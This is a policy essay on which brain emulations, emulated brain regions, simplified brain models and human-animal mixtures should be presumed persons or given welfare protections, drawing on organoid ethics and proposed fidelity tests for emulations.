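The number of neurons in a brain region is a poor guide to whether an emulation of it needs protection. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one have grown up clumsy but plainly conscious. An emulated cerebellum would have very little claim to be a person, even though it would have most of the neurons in a human brain.

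The proposals on organoids offer a better test. *Moral limits of brain organoid research* notes that American and Australian rules protect the people who donate the cells but ignore the welfare of the tissue. It suggests treating an organoid as possibly conscious once its structure resembles a fetal brain at 20 weeks. Most estimates put the start of consciousness later, but the earlier date allows for error. Researchers could also measure the complexity of a brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, which would be easier with an emulation because they could record every neuron. But the measure was developed on humans, so it would be weak evidence about consciousness in anything running on a chip.

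To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect most of one hemisphere but leave it alive in the skull with its blood supply. Nobody appoints a guardian for it. Recordings from such patients show slow waves like those of deep sleep, which suggests that the hemisphere is unconscious, though it could not report an experience if it had one.

McKeown defends continuing organoid research even if some of the tissue might come to suffer, because the medical benefits are so large. He concedes that this puts humans first and invites the charge of speciesism. He also argues that coming from human cells does not make the tissue's experience like a person's, because the tissue has no body or speech. That argument counts against giving an emulated brain region the right to leave its host, but would not justify hurting a region that could feel.

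Regulators could publish a list of exempt parts, such as the retina, the cerebellum and small patches of cortex. Researchers could run these without permission but would have to apply to run anything else. To stop hosts from abusing the list, regulators should exclude any part cut from an emulation that had already run as a whole, and require a new application to connect exempt parts or give one a body. *Moral limits of brain organoid research* notes that researchers are already trying to connect organoids to muscles and robots, and that organoids may need such contact with the world to develop advanced abilities.

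An emulated brain region that might feel but could never be a person should get minimum welfare protections, with anaesthesia and a limit on severe pain. Giving it human rights would add little, because it would have no plans for those rights to protect.

### A simplified model

Some hospitals already use models of particular human brains. Researchers in France have tested a method for planning epilepsy surgery that maps the main connections of a patient's brain with a scanner, represents each region by a few equations, and simulates seizures to find where they start. If the presumption covered everything made from a human brain, each of these models would be presumed a person, and the doctors would be deliberately giving it seizures.

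So the presumption needs a minimum level of detail. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite a list of eleven possible levels, from individual molecules to a single equation for a whole population of neurons. Nobody knows which level is detailed enough to produce a mind. Legislators could reasonably apply the presumption to whole-brain models that represent at least individual neurons and their connections, which would exclude the epilepsy models.

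A host could respond by merging neurons into groups until the model fell just short of the legal definition but could still do the accounts. To prevent this, the presumption should also apply to any model made from a person's brain that talks, remembers her life or makes plans, however few equations it uses. A chatbot trained on her diary would not qualify, because it is not made from her brain. It might have claims of its own, but another law would have to recognise them.

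### A mix of animal and human

Biologists already put human cells into animals. In 2013 a team in Rochester, New York, reported that mice with grafts of human glial cells, which support neurons, learned faster than ordinary mice. Nobody proposed giving the mice human rights, and doing so would have been odd, because their abilities were still those of mice.

In 2011 Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences suggested dividing experiments that put human material into animals into three groups. Most could go ahead under the ordinary rules for animal research. Experts should look closely at a smaller number, including any that might make an animal's brain work more like a human's. A few should not take place for now, such as putting enough human neural cells into a monkey that it might behave like a human. Because the groups depend on what the animal might become, researchers have to classify an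 experiment before they know its result.

The presumption of human rights works badly for mixtures because it has no natural cut-off. A few human connections should not make a mouse emulation a person. But a human emulation should not lose its rights because its host replaced a tenth of its cortex with a monkey's, and a rule based on counting neurons would encourage hosts to make such replacements. Officials could instead look at how the mixture began. An emulation that started as a human brain should keep the presumption whatever its host adds or removes. If it started as an animal brain, it should have that animal's protection, plus regular checks for abilities the animal never had. *Moral limits of brain organoid research* similarly recommends screening organoids for advanced abilities and meeting any social or other needs that come with them.

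This rule would also fail for a model assembled from equal parts human and animal. Nobody could say what such a being would need or suffer, so it would be reasonable to refuse permission to run it.

### What fidelity tests can add

Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests that compare an emulation with its original. Some examine the network, such as how often neurons fire and how they respond to a stimulus. Others examine the mind, including memory, language, planning, and recall of events from the person's life. The purpose is to measure likeness, so an emulation of a woman with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

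Such tests would be most useful for catching degradation. The original could take them before her scan, and the emulation could take them as soon as it started running, before its new life had time to change its personality. If its scores later fell and there was no record of an edit it had agreed to, inspectors would have reason to suspect the host.

A host could impair an emulation without editing it. A computer advances a brain model in small time steps, and a host could typically halve its computing bill by doubling the length of each step. But if the steps are too long, the simulated neurons begin to fire in artificial unison. Linssen and Koene warn that people who could afford only cheap emulations might live with mental impairments, perhaps including disorders that do not occur in nature. They suggest making operators liable for damage from running a model at too low a fidelity, and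 treating minimum fidelity as a kind of human right.

The tests could not establish who has moral status. Linssen and Koene point out that there is no agreement on which mental capacity confers it, and they regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. A score for likeness would not prove whether an emulation feels. An infant's scores should change as it grows, and a mixture has no single original to resemble.

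Hosts could also train an emulation to pass the test, just as a hobbyist trained the virtual fly on one music track. Examiners should therefore use questions the host has never seen. They might ask the dead bookkeeper's sister about a holiday that no document mentions, then see whether the emulation remembers it. If it doesn't, the host should have to pay for an investigation and any repair the emulation accepts, and the host's duties to the emulation should stay the same as before the test.
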